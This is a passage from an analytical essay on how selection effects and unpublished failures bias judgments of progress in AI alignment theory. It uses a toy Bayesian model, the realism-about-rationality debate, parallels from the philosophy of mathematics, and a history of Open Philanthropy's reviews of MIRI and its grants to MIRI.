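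The 2025 edition has a section for inactive work, headed "Graveyard", and another for organizations that were active but had published no technical safety work that year that the compilers knew of. This is an improvement, especially because it distinguishes work that has ended from work that may be continuing unpublished. But the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and finding out why a theory project ended would often take longer, even if the people who ended it cooperated.

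### Failures that theorists do publish

Some alignment theorists do report the shortcomings of their own proposals. Soares and colleagues did so in their 2015 paper on corrigibility, as did Garrabrant and colleagues in their paper on logical induction.

Other researchers have published a negative result as their main finding. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, asked whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. They represented a person's preferences as a reward function $R$, and the way she turns preferences into behaviour as a "planner" $p$. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, where

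$$p(R) = \pi .$$

Suppose someone always picks cake over salad. She may like cake and choose well, or she may like salad and choose as badly as possible. She may also have no preference and take cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer won't show which one is right.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails as well. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour, and define a second planner by $p'(R) = p(-R)$. Then

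$$p'(-R) = p(R) = \pi ,$$

so the second planner, combined with the opposite preferences, fits equally well. A computer program for the second pair needs little more than two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite. To infer preferences, the system needs assumptions about how people depart from rationality, and observed behaviour can't supply those assumptions.

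Armstrong and Mindermann's result is bad news for the hope of inferring reward from behaviour alone, but it is a successful formalization. They needed exact definitions of behaviour, planner and reward before they could prove anything. The impossibility result about Gaifman's condition on universal claims is also a successful formalization, so a count of formal results should include both as successes.

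A concept that resists formal statement leaves much less of a written record. Soares gives a rare example. He suspects that some dangers arise only when an AI system is "reasoning about the real world", which chess and Go programs don't do, and he tries to say what this means. One possible definition is that the possibilities the system considers must literally include reality, but ancient humans reasoned well without any idea that physical equations describe the universe. Another is that the system must contain a little representation of the whole of reality, but Soares can't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would count as one and a chessboard would not. He stops there and says that the questions themselves are probably confused.

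Soares never reached a definition, so this attempt could not produce a theorem. He recorded it in a few paragraphs of a post about MIRI's strategy, where someone compiling a list of research results is unlikely to look. He also complains that AI has no venue for announcing that one has become slightly less confused about something. He admits that his own academic papers poorly explain what he had been confused about. Even a successful formalization can therefore reach readers without the failed definitions that came before it.

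The published failures don't make up for the missing ones. Theorists can publish an impossibility proof because it is a theorem, and a partial solution because part of it works. Attempts are most likely to go unrecorded when nobody could write down a satisfactory definition, and these attempts bear most directly on whether the field's concepts are clear.

### Measurements from social science

Nobody has measured how many failed formalizations go unpublished, but social scientists have measured a similar loss in their own work. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014) followed 221 studies from a programme that runs survey experiments for American researchers. The programme kept a list of every experiment it ran, so they could include unpublished ones.

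Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up about 65 percent of studies with null results (those that found no clear effect), compared with about 4 percent of those with strong results. About 21 percent of the null results were published, against 62 percent of the strong ones. Most of the loss happened before any editor saw a manuscript. Among the studies that were written up, publication rates were similar, at roughly 60 percent for null results and 64 percent for strong ones. Many researchers said they dropped null results because they saw no chance of publishing them, even when they found them interesting.

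In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared standard psychology articles with Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the 152 standard articles but only 44 percent of the 71 Registered Reports. Part of the gap may come from the choice of hypotheses, since researchers may use Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, and many of these reports were replications. Among those that tested new ideas, the figure was still only 50 percent.

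If half of all attempts at formalization succeeded, and theorists published successes and failures at the rates Franco and colleagues found for survey experiments, about 75 percent of the published attempts would be successes. The real figure could be much higher or lower. A survey experiment ends on a known date with a result that others can classify, while a theorist can always try one more definition, or narrow the concept until something works and report that as a success. Alignment researchers also post much of their work on forums without an editor's approval, which should make failures easier to share, but MIRI's main reasons for secrecy don't apply to survey research.

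Unpublished failures also do different damage in theoretical work than in psychology. When psychologists publish mainly positive results, some of those results are flukes that later studies fail to repeat. A correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts went unpublished, but readers can misjudge how often such attempts succeed and which concepts people have already tried and failed to define.

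## What a run of successes does and does not show

Researchers try to formalize the concepts that look tractable, sometimes define a narrower version, and often don't publish their failures. A small numerical model illustrates the combined effect of these three filters. Its numbers are invented because nobody has a complete list of alignment concepts or knows how many of them are clear.

### Forty concepts

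Suppose a field uses 40 informal concepts, 16 clear and 24 unclear. Researchers try to formalize the 18 that look tractable, of which 12 are clear and 6 are unclear. Each of the 6 unclear concepts has a tractable version that someone could define and publish under the same name. Success here means only that someone publishes an exact definition and proves theorems about it. By this standard, researchers succeed with 11 of the clear concepts and 4 of the unclear ones.

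| | Clear | Unclear | Total | Share clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 16 | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| Attempted | 12 | 6 | 18 | 67% |
| Formalized | 11 | 4 | 15 | 73% |
| Attempted without success | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| Never attempted | 4 | 18 | 22 | 18% |

Researchers succeed in 15 of 18 attempts, or 83 percent. If they publish none of their failures, outsiders see 15 successes in 15 attempts. An outsider who examines the successes will find that 73 percent of those concepts were clear. If he assumes the same of the 22 concepts nobody has attempted, he will expect about 16 of them to be clear, when only 4 are.

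### What one success is worth

To find out how strongly a success indicates clarity, compare how often clear and unclear concepts end up formalized. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{formalized} \mid \text{clear})}{P(\text{formalized} \mid \text{unclear})} = \frac{11/16}{4/24} \approx 4.1 .$$

Before the outcome is known, the odds that a concept is clear are 16 to 24. Multiplying them by 4.1 gives about 11 to 4, or the 73 percent in the table. A success is therefore evidence that the formalized concept is clear.

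Most of this evidence comes from researchers' choice of which concepts to attempt. They attempt 75 percent of the clear concepts and 25 percent of the unclear ones, a ratio of 3. Of those they attempt, they succeed with 11 of 12 clear concepts and 4 of 6 unclear ones, a ratio of about 1.4. The two ratios multiply to 4.1. Someone who already knows that competent people thought a concept worth attempting should be 67 percent confident that it is clear. Learning that they succeeded should raise that confidence only to 73 percent.

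She would learn more from a failure. Attempts on unclear concepts fail four times as often as attempts on clear ones (2 in 6 against 1 in 12), so a failure should lower her confidence that the concept is clear from 67 to 33 percent. When theorists don't write up their failures, outsiders don't see the more informative results.

The ratio of 4.1 also depends on how hard it is to find a tractable version of an unclear concept. Suppose it were easy, and researchers "succeeded" with 15 of the 24 unclear concepts instead of 4. The likelihood ratio would fall to

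$$\frac{11/16}{15/24} = 1.1 ,$$

and only 42 percent of the formalized concepts would be clear, hardly more than the 40 percent in the whole field. The list of successes would meanwhile have grown from 15 to 26. It would look more impressive, and each entry would be almost worthless as evidence of clarity.

Alignment theory may be moving in this direction in places, since several of its definitions share the framework of causal models. A shared framework makes it easier both to define a clear concept and to define something that merely resembles an unclear one. Later definitions in the same framework are therefore weaker evidence than the first, unless someone checks how well each fits the informal concept.

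### What the run says about the other concepts

If all 40 concepts were clear, and researchers still had time for 18 attempts and succeeded with 11 out of 12 clear concepts, they would average 16.5 successes. In the model's field, where most concepts are unclear, they average 15. Even with all concepts clear, they would have 15 or fewer successes about 19 percent of the time. So an outsider who counts 15 successes has learned almost nothing about which field he is looking at. The count depends mainly on how many attempts researchers make and how well they choose them.

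A concept that nobody has tried to formalize is less likely to be clear. In the model, 40 percent of concepts are clear, and researchers pass over 25 percent of the clear ones and 75 percent of the unclear ones, so a concept they passed over has only an 18 percent chance of being clear. The chance is lower because of how researchers choose concepts, and their successes with other concepts don't lower it further or raise it back.

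Successes can still produce new mathematics that helps with the remaining concepts, which is a reason to expect more concepts to become tractable. An outsider should judge the strength of this reason by whether anyone has reused the methods, because the number of definitions doesn't show it.

### Tractability as a symptom of clarity

One reply to the selection objection is that researchers make progress on a concept because it is clear. People who already agree on how to apply a concept can tell whether a proposed definition fits, so they waste less time. On this view, choosing tractable concepts is a good way to choose clear ones.

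The model already assumes some of this, and the assumption can be stronger or weaker. In the table below, 18 of the 40 concepts are always tractable, and researchers attempt only those. They succeed with 11 out of 12 clear concepts and 2 out of 3 unclear ones.

| Link between tractability and clarity | Clear concepts among the 18 tractable ones | Success rate | Share clear among successes | Share clear among the other 22 |
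|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 (average) | 77% | 48% | 40% |
| Moderate (as above) | 12 | 83% | 73% | 18% |
| Strong | 15 | 88% | 87% | 5% |

The stronger the link between tractability and clarity, the more the successes show, and the worse the outlook for the remaining concepts. Anyone who defends the field's record by saying that tractability is a sign of clarity has to accept that intractable concepts are probably confused. If the remaining concepts are as clear as any others, the successes show much less than they were supposed to. The success rate hardly differs between the rows, so a published record can't settle which row describes alignment theory.

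The link may not be very strong, because the Big Push made sense for decades before economists had the mathematics to model it. If alignment researchers often have clear concepts that they lack the mathematics to model, more of the neglected concepts are clear than the bottom row implies, and the successes are due more to convenient mathematics.

### Hard cases and random cases

Defenders of agent foundations can also point out that logical uncertainty did not look easy, since decades of earlier work had not settled what criteria a solution should meet. MIRI picked the topic partly for its tractability, but nobody could have been sure of a result.

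Success with a hard concept is strong evidence that the concept was clear only if the same result would have been much less likely with an unclear one. Suppose researchers would succeed with a hard concept 20 percent of the time if it were clear and 2 percent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, much higher than in the model. But if they would succeed with equally hard, unclear concepts 15 percent of the time, because they settled for something narrower, the ratio would be only 1.3. Logical induction does well by this standard, because a definition of the wrong thing would probably not have had ten properties that people had asked for beyond those it was designed to satisfy.

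The case is weaker evidence about other hard concepts. Error tolerance and value specification also looked hard, and by MIRI's own scores its researchers made much less progress on them. Anyone who picks the successful topic afterwards to show what happens with hard topics repeats the original selection on a smaller scale.

Successes would support a general conclusion if researchers agreed in advance which concepts were hardest and then formalized those, because they could reasonably expect to formalize the easier ones too. This reasoning assumes that alignment concepts can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, which may not be true. The mathematics behind logical induction (computability, betting and fixed points) is difficult, but it doesn't help anyone decide when influence over another person is legitimate, which is the main question that definitions of manipulation leave open.

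Choosing concepts at random would avoid that problem. In the original model, suppose researchers draw 10 of the 40 concepts by lot and attempt them all, and suppose the concepts they had thought intractable are in fact intractable. Only 15 of the 40 can then be formalized, so they should expect 3.75 successes, a rate of 38 percent instead of 83. Eight successes would not be surprising if they had picked the ten concepts themselves, but with a random draw the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 400. If they got eight anyway, they would have to conclude that far more than 15 of the concepts could be formalized.

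Even a random sample would measure how many concepts people can formalize, not how many are clear. In the model, 4 of the 15 successes are narrower versions of a confused concept, so someone would still have to compare each definition with the informal concept.

### How clean are the concepts to begin with?

The model started from a field where 40 percent of the concepts are clear. People who start from other estimates should reach different conclusions from the same events, even if they agree about how researchers choose concepts and how often researchers succeed.

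| Starting estimate that a concept is clear | After someone formalizes it | If nobody attempts it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4% |
| 40% | 73% | 18% |
| 80% | 94% | 57% |

Alignment researchers have argued at length about this starting estimate. In 2018 Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for a mindset that favours a high one, and said his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to his doubts about that mindset. Physicists, he noted, can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment. Realists about rationality, as Ngo described them, expect intelligence and reasoning to be more like momentum. They find it natural that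 there should be an ideal decision theory, or one correct degree of belief for any given body of evidence.

Ngo's main reason for doubt was that every known intelligence is messy, including people, animals and neural networks. He said he was explaining his position, not trying to prove it. He also suspected that the community around MIRI tends to attract people who already find realism plausible. If so, agreement within that community about which concepts are clear is weaker evidence than it appears.

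Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that this didn't count against MIRI's research. Biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness from first principles, but they still have a theory of evolution and have built further theories on the concept of fitness, such as kin selection. Demski expected something comparable for rational agents. His reply weakens the case for treating a messy concept as an unclear one. Competent biologists largely agree on how to apply "fitness", and the concept gives sensible results in new cases, so it can count as clear even though it isn't simple to calculate.

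Ngo then restated his worry that a concept may work well in ordinary cases and break down at the extreme. We can compare the fitness of two animals, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, and he thought "perfect rationality" might be similar. This matters for alignment because researchers care most about systems far more capable than any that existed when people formed the concepts. Demski answered that logical induction was a move away from perfect rationality, since it describes a reasoner with limited computing power. He had a point, although many of the properties proved for logical inductors hold only in the limit of infinite time.

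Vanessa Kosoy, one of the inventors of infra-Bayesianism, defended a stronger form of realism. In her view, theories get messier as they describe more particular things. Geologists can hope for a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible, but nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A human brain is like Africa, one arbitrary example with many accidental details. A theory of intelligence in general would describe the whole range of possible minds, so it could be simple even if every actual mind is complicated.

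A critic objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The standard way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. Computer scientists have found methods that take about $n^{2.8}$ and $n^{2.4}$ steps, but these are much more complicated. The best algorithms for intelligence could be even more complicated. Kosoy replied that mathematicians might prove that faster methods become more complicated without end, and that such a proof would be a clear and general theory of the problem. Her reply is persuasive about whether a theory can exist, but it is less helpful to engineers, who would still have to understand the complicated algorithm they were working with.

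Another participant doubted that much could be built on an imprecise theory. A programmer who adds two numbers in a modern language can ignore the machinery underneath because the result is practically always right, and other programmers can build on her work without checking it. A theory that is only roughly right can guide things built directly on it, but errors accumulate with each further layer. He thought MIRI's theories were at least two layers away from real AI systems. Someone replied that theories of liberty and business management are far from exact, yet people have used them to build working governments and companies. But those people could see their mistakes and correct them, and the people who worry most about advanced AI doubt that they will be able to do the same.

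Ngo says he has since changed his mind dramatically, and he now holds a view very close to the realism he once criticized. Yet he also considers several current alignment concepts, including scheming, too vague or confused for clear thinking. These opinions are compatible. In 1700 the concept of infinity was still unclear, even though there was a clean theory of infinite sizes to be discovered. Realism is a reason to expect that researchers will eventually find good definitions in alignment. It is much weaker evidence that the concepts they use now are clear, so even a realist can start from 40 percent or lower.

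### The same argument about mathematics in science

Scientists and philosophers have had a similar debate about mathematics. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, asked why mathematical concepts describe nature so well when mathematicians choose the advanced ones mostly for their beauty and the clever arguments they allow. Nothing in everyday experience suggests complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, but physicists can hardly state the laws of quantum mechanics without them. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4 percent, and it later proved accurate to within a ten-thousandth of a percent. Wigner compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens one door after another on the first or second try.

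Mathematics may succeed in physics partly because physicists choose which problems to work on. Hamming (1980), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, observed that science answers comparatively few problems. He thought it had contributed nothing to answering age-old questions about truth, beauty and justice. He also pointed out that scientists change the mathematics when it fails. Single numbers didn't work for forces, so people invented vectors, which have a direction as well as a size. A history that recorded only the mathematics that finally worked would make mathematics look more reliable than it was.

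Hamming also argued that some discoveries come from the tools and not from the world. He borrowed a story from the astronomer Arthur Eddington about men who fish with a net, examine their catch and conclude that fish in the sea have a minimum size. One of his own examples is that about 60 percent of physical constants begin with 1, 2 or 3, which he considered mainly an artefact of how we use numbers. On a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, numbers from 1 up to 4 occupy 60 percent of the distance from 1 to 10, so if constants are spread evenly over that scale, about 60 percent of them will begin with 1, 2 or 3.

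The philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers proposed dividing the number of pages containing scientifically applicable results by the number of pages that pure mathematicians have produced. She expects the fraction to be very low, and concludes that mathematics is unreasonably ineffective. *Mathematics Is Physics* (2015) quotes her proposal and replies that even 0.01 percent would be remarkably high, given how improbable such success would be by chance, and that mathematics isn't the same thing as its literature. The second reply is fair, because a page of a calculus textbook should count for more than a page nobody has read since 1910. Counting alignment concepts involves the same difficulty, because splitting "corrigibility" into four concepts while leaving "human values" as one changes the success rate even though nothing new has been learned.

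The philosopher Mark Wilson examined a more radical view, which he called mathematical opportunism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics*, an opportunist thinks that mathematics succeeds in science only when the available techniques happen to suit the physical system, and that this rarely happens. Wilson took this view seriously but eventually sided with the "honest optimist", who, like Leonhard Euler, keeps extending the techniques to cover more of the world. *On Optimism and Opportunism in Applied Mathematics* (Stoeltzner, 2003) treats the two attitudes as modes of one strategy, with the balance between them depending on the state of the field. This also seems right for alignment theory. A young field with few techniques has to be opportunistic, but its members should then expect their early successes to reflect the techniques they had.

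Supporters of the selection argument often admit that it doesn't explain everything about physics. Hamming concluded that all his explanations together were not enough. In his Physics Today column *Reasonably effective*, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared selection to drawing a bull's-eye around an arrow after it has landed. He considered selection part of the explanation, but added that a search for beautiful mathematical laws could not have succeeded if there had been none to find.

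Wigner's best evidence against a pure selection story is the helium atom, where he says physicists "got something out" of the equations that they had not put in. Werner Heisenberg's original rules for quantum mechanics applied only to motions that repeat regularly. Physicists rewrote the rules using matrices and got the right answer for hydrogen. This was not very surprising, because Heisenberg had drawn on the older theory of hydrogen to find his rules. The two electrons in helium don't move in the required way, so the original rules didn't apply to them. The matrix theory still gave helium's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million.

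Such a test is informative because it can fail. Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of the matrix theory, told Wigner that a disagreement at this stage would have left physicists helpless, at least for a time. But passing the test isn't conclusive. Wigner also discusses the free-electron theory of metals, which predicts many properties marvellously well although physicists regard it as a crude approximation. Failures are also missing from the historical record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Simons's suggestion that physicists may have been desperate enough to try anything, in which case we would need to know what else they tried before matrices.

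Maxwell's equations, which Soares used to illustrate deconfusion, passed the same kind of test. Maxwell added a term partly for symmetry, and Heinrich Hertz later found the radio waves the equations predicted. Alignment theory has few comparable successes. The ten further properties of logical inductors come closest, since nobody built them in one by one. But people had already asked for those properties, and no measurement independent of their intuitions confirmed the result.

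A test of this kind would greatly change the numbers in the model. Suppose someone checks each of the 15 definitions against cases not used in writing it, and 9 of the 11 definitions of clear concepts pass but only 1 of the 4 definitions of unclear ones does. The likelihood ratio for a definition that passes is (9/16) ÷ (1/24), or 13.5, and 90 percent of the concepts behind the surviving definitions are clear. The test does not change the share of clear concepts among the 22 that nobody attempted, which is still only 18 percent.

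## How formal results affect judgments of progress and the funding of theory

Funders of alignment theory must decide before anyone knows whether a definition holds up in a highly capable AI system, so they have to judge a research programme by what it has produced so far. Theorems are among the few products they can ask experts to check. The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that published its reasons for funding MIRI, along with many of the reviews behind its first decision.

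### Twelve reviewers

In 2016 MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a system can reason about its own reasoning. The sample leaned toward work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether MIRI's next hire was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have worked on.

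The twelve reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The outside reviewers did not see the logical induction result, which was still unpublished and which MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

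Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the outsiders and the advisers answered different questions. The outsiders judged whether a paper was sound and new, what it added to the theory of reasoning, and how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. On difficulty, a typical answer might be that a graduate student could do it in a month. The advisers judged whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

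The reviews of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, show why it helps to separate these questions. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must then check proofs about its own successor, and so on. Gödel's theorems show that a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't automatically trust every proof written in its own system. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that lets such reasoning continue through any chosen number of levels, but each extra level requires a stronger mathematical assumption.

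The paper that did best as mathematics was rated no better than average for its relevance to safety. The outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and thought there were easier ways around the problem even for systems that do prove theorems. The other adviser found it about as promising as other safety proposals.

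*Inductive Coherence*, an earlier paper on logical uncertainty, did worse on both counts. One outsider saw no reason to think the properties it guaranteed were the right ones, and noted that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Another wanted examples where the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. An adviser pointed out that the guarantee covers only what a system will eventually believe. A system could satisfy it while being certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. A system that never noticed certain patterns could still be perfectly safe if it knew how uncertain to be.

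Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

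### Soares's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of the criticism and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor a companion paper on learning from delayed feedback was compelling alone. He thought the interesting discovery was that the obvious method for respecting logical relations between statements clashed with the obvious method for learning statistical patterns. Trying to combine them had led to logical induction. When a reviewer found gaps in a proof in the companion paper, Soares admitted it was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

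Soares also explained why MIRI used logic even though it didn't expect advanced AI systems to be built from logic. A large body of mathematics already existed for representing logical sentences, which made them a convenient way to study logical uncertainty. Elsewhere he called the problem "surprisingly tractable". These remarks are unusually direct evidence that existing mathematics influenced which version of a concept MIRI studied. Soares's defence was that some deep problems might be easy but badly suited to standard methods, so academics would overlook them. A small group could then do well by working on problems that established researchers had no tools for.

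Soares thought the main disagreement was about two questions that the papers could not settle: how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. People's answers to these questions could affect how important they found a theorem, however modest or brilliant it was.

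Before the reviews, Soares estimated a 20 percent chance that outsiders would call *Inductive Coherence* good, 60 percent that they would call it "meh" and 20 percent that they would call it bad. MIRI also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made real progress.

If this was right, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a valuable paper has an 80 percent chance of a lukewarm or bad review, as in his forecast. Even if a worthless paper is certain to get such a review, it is only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to get one as a valuable paper. An enthusiastic review could give a funder much stronger evidence. If outsiders praise 20 percent of valuable papers and 5 percent of worthless ones, a valuable paper is four times as likely to be praised.

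This defence is dangerous because a group that says in advance that criticism will mean little is hard to prove wrong. Open Philanthropy took the warning seriously but saw no compelling alternative to expert review, other than the long conversations it was already having.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to judging research by how impressive it is. In comments that Soares included with his reply, he argued that a difficult proof often means that researchers are still confused and grasping at complicated results. He expected useful safety techniques to have simple cores that a reviewer might think anyone could have invented. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for making an agent indifferent to its off switch had failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because it turned a vague worry into an open problem. On this view, the funder's reviewers might be measuring the wrong thing.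 But his standard is much harder for outsiders to apply, because a bad idea can also seem to make things clearer.

### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and instead gave it $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. The formal results had counted against MIRI, so Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for other reasons.

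Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more technical people into the field, and valued having some researchers who thought unusually hard about how standard approaches could fail. MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, and its new machine-learning agenda might turn out better. Traditional funders were unlikely to support it. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

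Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose a figure that it thought would accurately signal that it saw real value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

### One very positive review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount was two and a half times that of its earlier grant, and the new grant came sooner than Open Philanthropy had planned. The first reason it gave was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, was regarded in the field as outstanding, and had impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

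Open Philanthropy's other reason was unrelated to MIRI's research. It had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach. The size of the grant also depended on MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere.

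Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make such a grant on the basis of one review, but it considered this review a significant addition to the case it had already made for MIRI. It was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. However, it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

This is a careful use of the evidence, and Soares's forecast helps explain why one enthusiastic review could reasonably outweigh several lukewarm ones. But the review may also have reached the decision through a selection effect. Suppose again that an expert has a 20 percent chance of being enthusiastic about valuable work and a 5 percent chance of being enthusiastic about worthless work. One expert chosen in advance who turns out to be enthusiastic favours "valuable" by 4 to 1. If the funder consults 13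 experts and would give the same weight to an enthusiast among any of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{13} \approx 95\% \quad \text{(valuable)}, \qquad 1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\% \quad \text{(worthless)}.$$

Learning that at least one reviewer was enthusiastic now favours "valuable" by only about 1.9 to 1. The evidence in the real case was stronger, because most of the earlier reviewers had read other papers and this reviewer had unusually strong credentials. Still, a funder should count how many people it asked before deciding how much weight to give one person's praise.

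### Good mathematics and useful mathematics

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had described his doubts about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of its agenda that included logical uncertainty. He led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, but the view was his own, and colleagues disagreed with parts of it.

Dewey thought MIRI's aim was a complete and principled description of how a system should reason and make decisions. He agreed with MIRI that existing descriptions were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he had found no case where anyone had used such a description to fix a real AI system or design a better one. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power, seemed to him very close to MIRI's research, and it had not been used this way either. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him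 that AIXI inspired their work, which he considered a much weaker point in its favour.

He estimated a 20 percent chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems if it reached maturity while little other alignment work was done. He lowered the figure to about 10 percent because other work might make the research unnecessary, particularly training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

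Soares answered that early choices that look minor can cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. Another commenter worried that learning from people looked more promising only because fewer critics had examined it. If so, this younger idea compared well partly because its failures had not yet been found.

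Dewey's 10 percent helps separate what a theorem shows from what a funder wants to know. Leaving aside any benefit from unfinished work, the chance that an agenda helps is

$$P(\text{helps}) = P(\text{matures}) \times P(\text{helps} \mid \text{matures}).$$

Suppose logical induction doubled the chance that MIRI's agenda would mature, from 20 to 40 percent. Using Dewey's figure of 10 percent for the chance that a mature agenda would help, the overall chance that the agenda helps would rise from 2 to 4 percent. This would be a good reason to give more money, even though the theorem provided no new evidence of relevance. But further theorems of the same kind could not raise the overall chance above 10 percent. To do that, someone would have to show that the finished theory would apply to real systems, or that the alternatives would fail.

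The 2017 review was clearly relevant to whether MIRI could do excellent technical work, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether the reviewer also thought logical induction would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's continued scepticism suggests that it still doubted the work's relevance.

MIRI's formal successes were also not in the areas its funder's advisers favored most. Dewey reported that the advisers consistently found value specification and error tolerance, including corrigibility, more promising than highly reliable agent design. MIRI scored its own progress lowest in those two areas. A funder who rewarded MIRI for its strongest result was therefore rewarding work in an area its own advisers considered less promising. However, the grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on any part of its research.

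### More money and fewer publications

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew after MIRI began keeping most of its research private in November 2018. This doesn't fit a simple account in which formal results bring in funding.

| Year | Amount | Per year | Main reasons Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Value outside the reviewed research; doubt about its own assessment |
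| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | Review of logical induction; less concern about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | Combined judgments of a committee |

The 2019 grant added to the one from 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, but that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount. It explained the 2020 grant in almost the same words. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money would give it $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of its predicted budget. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had joined Open Philanthropy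 as a funding partner.

The four grants total about $14.6 million, and Open Philanthropy cited a particular formal result as a reason for only one of them, worth about a quarter of the total. Logical induction may still have influenced the others by permanently improving the committee's opinion of MIRI, and committee members may have known about unpublished work. The public record is least informative about the largest grant, because Open Philanthropy explained it only by combined judgments, so outsiders can't tell how much anyone relied on formal results.

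### Who pays for theory in 2025 and 2026

Governments now fund some of this research. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, open to researchers in many disciplines. The first round grew to over £27 million for more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Backers include the Canadian AI safety institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Applications have closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to make other academic grants.

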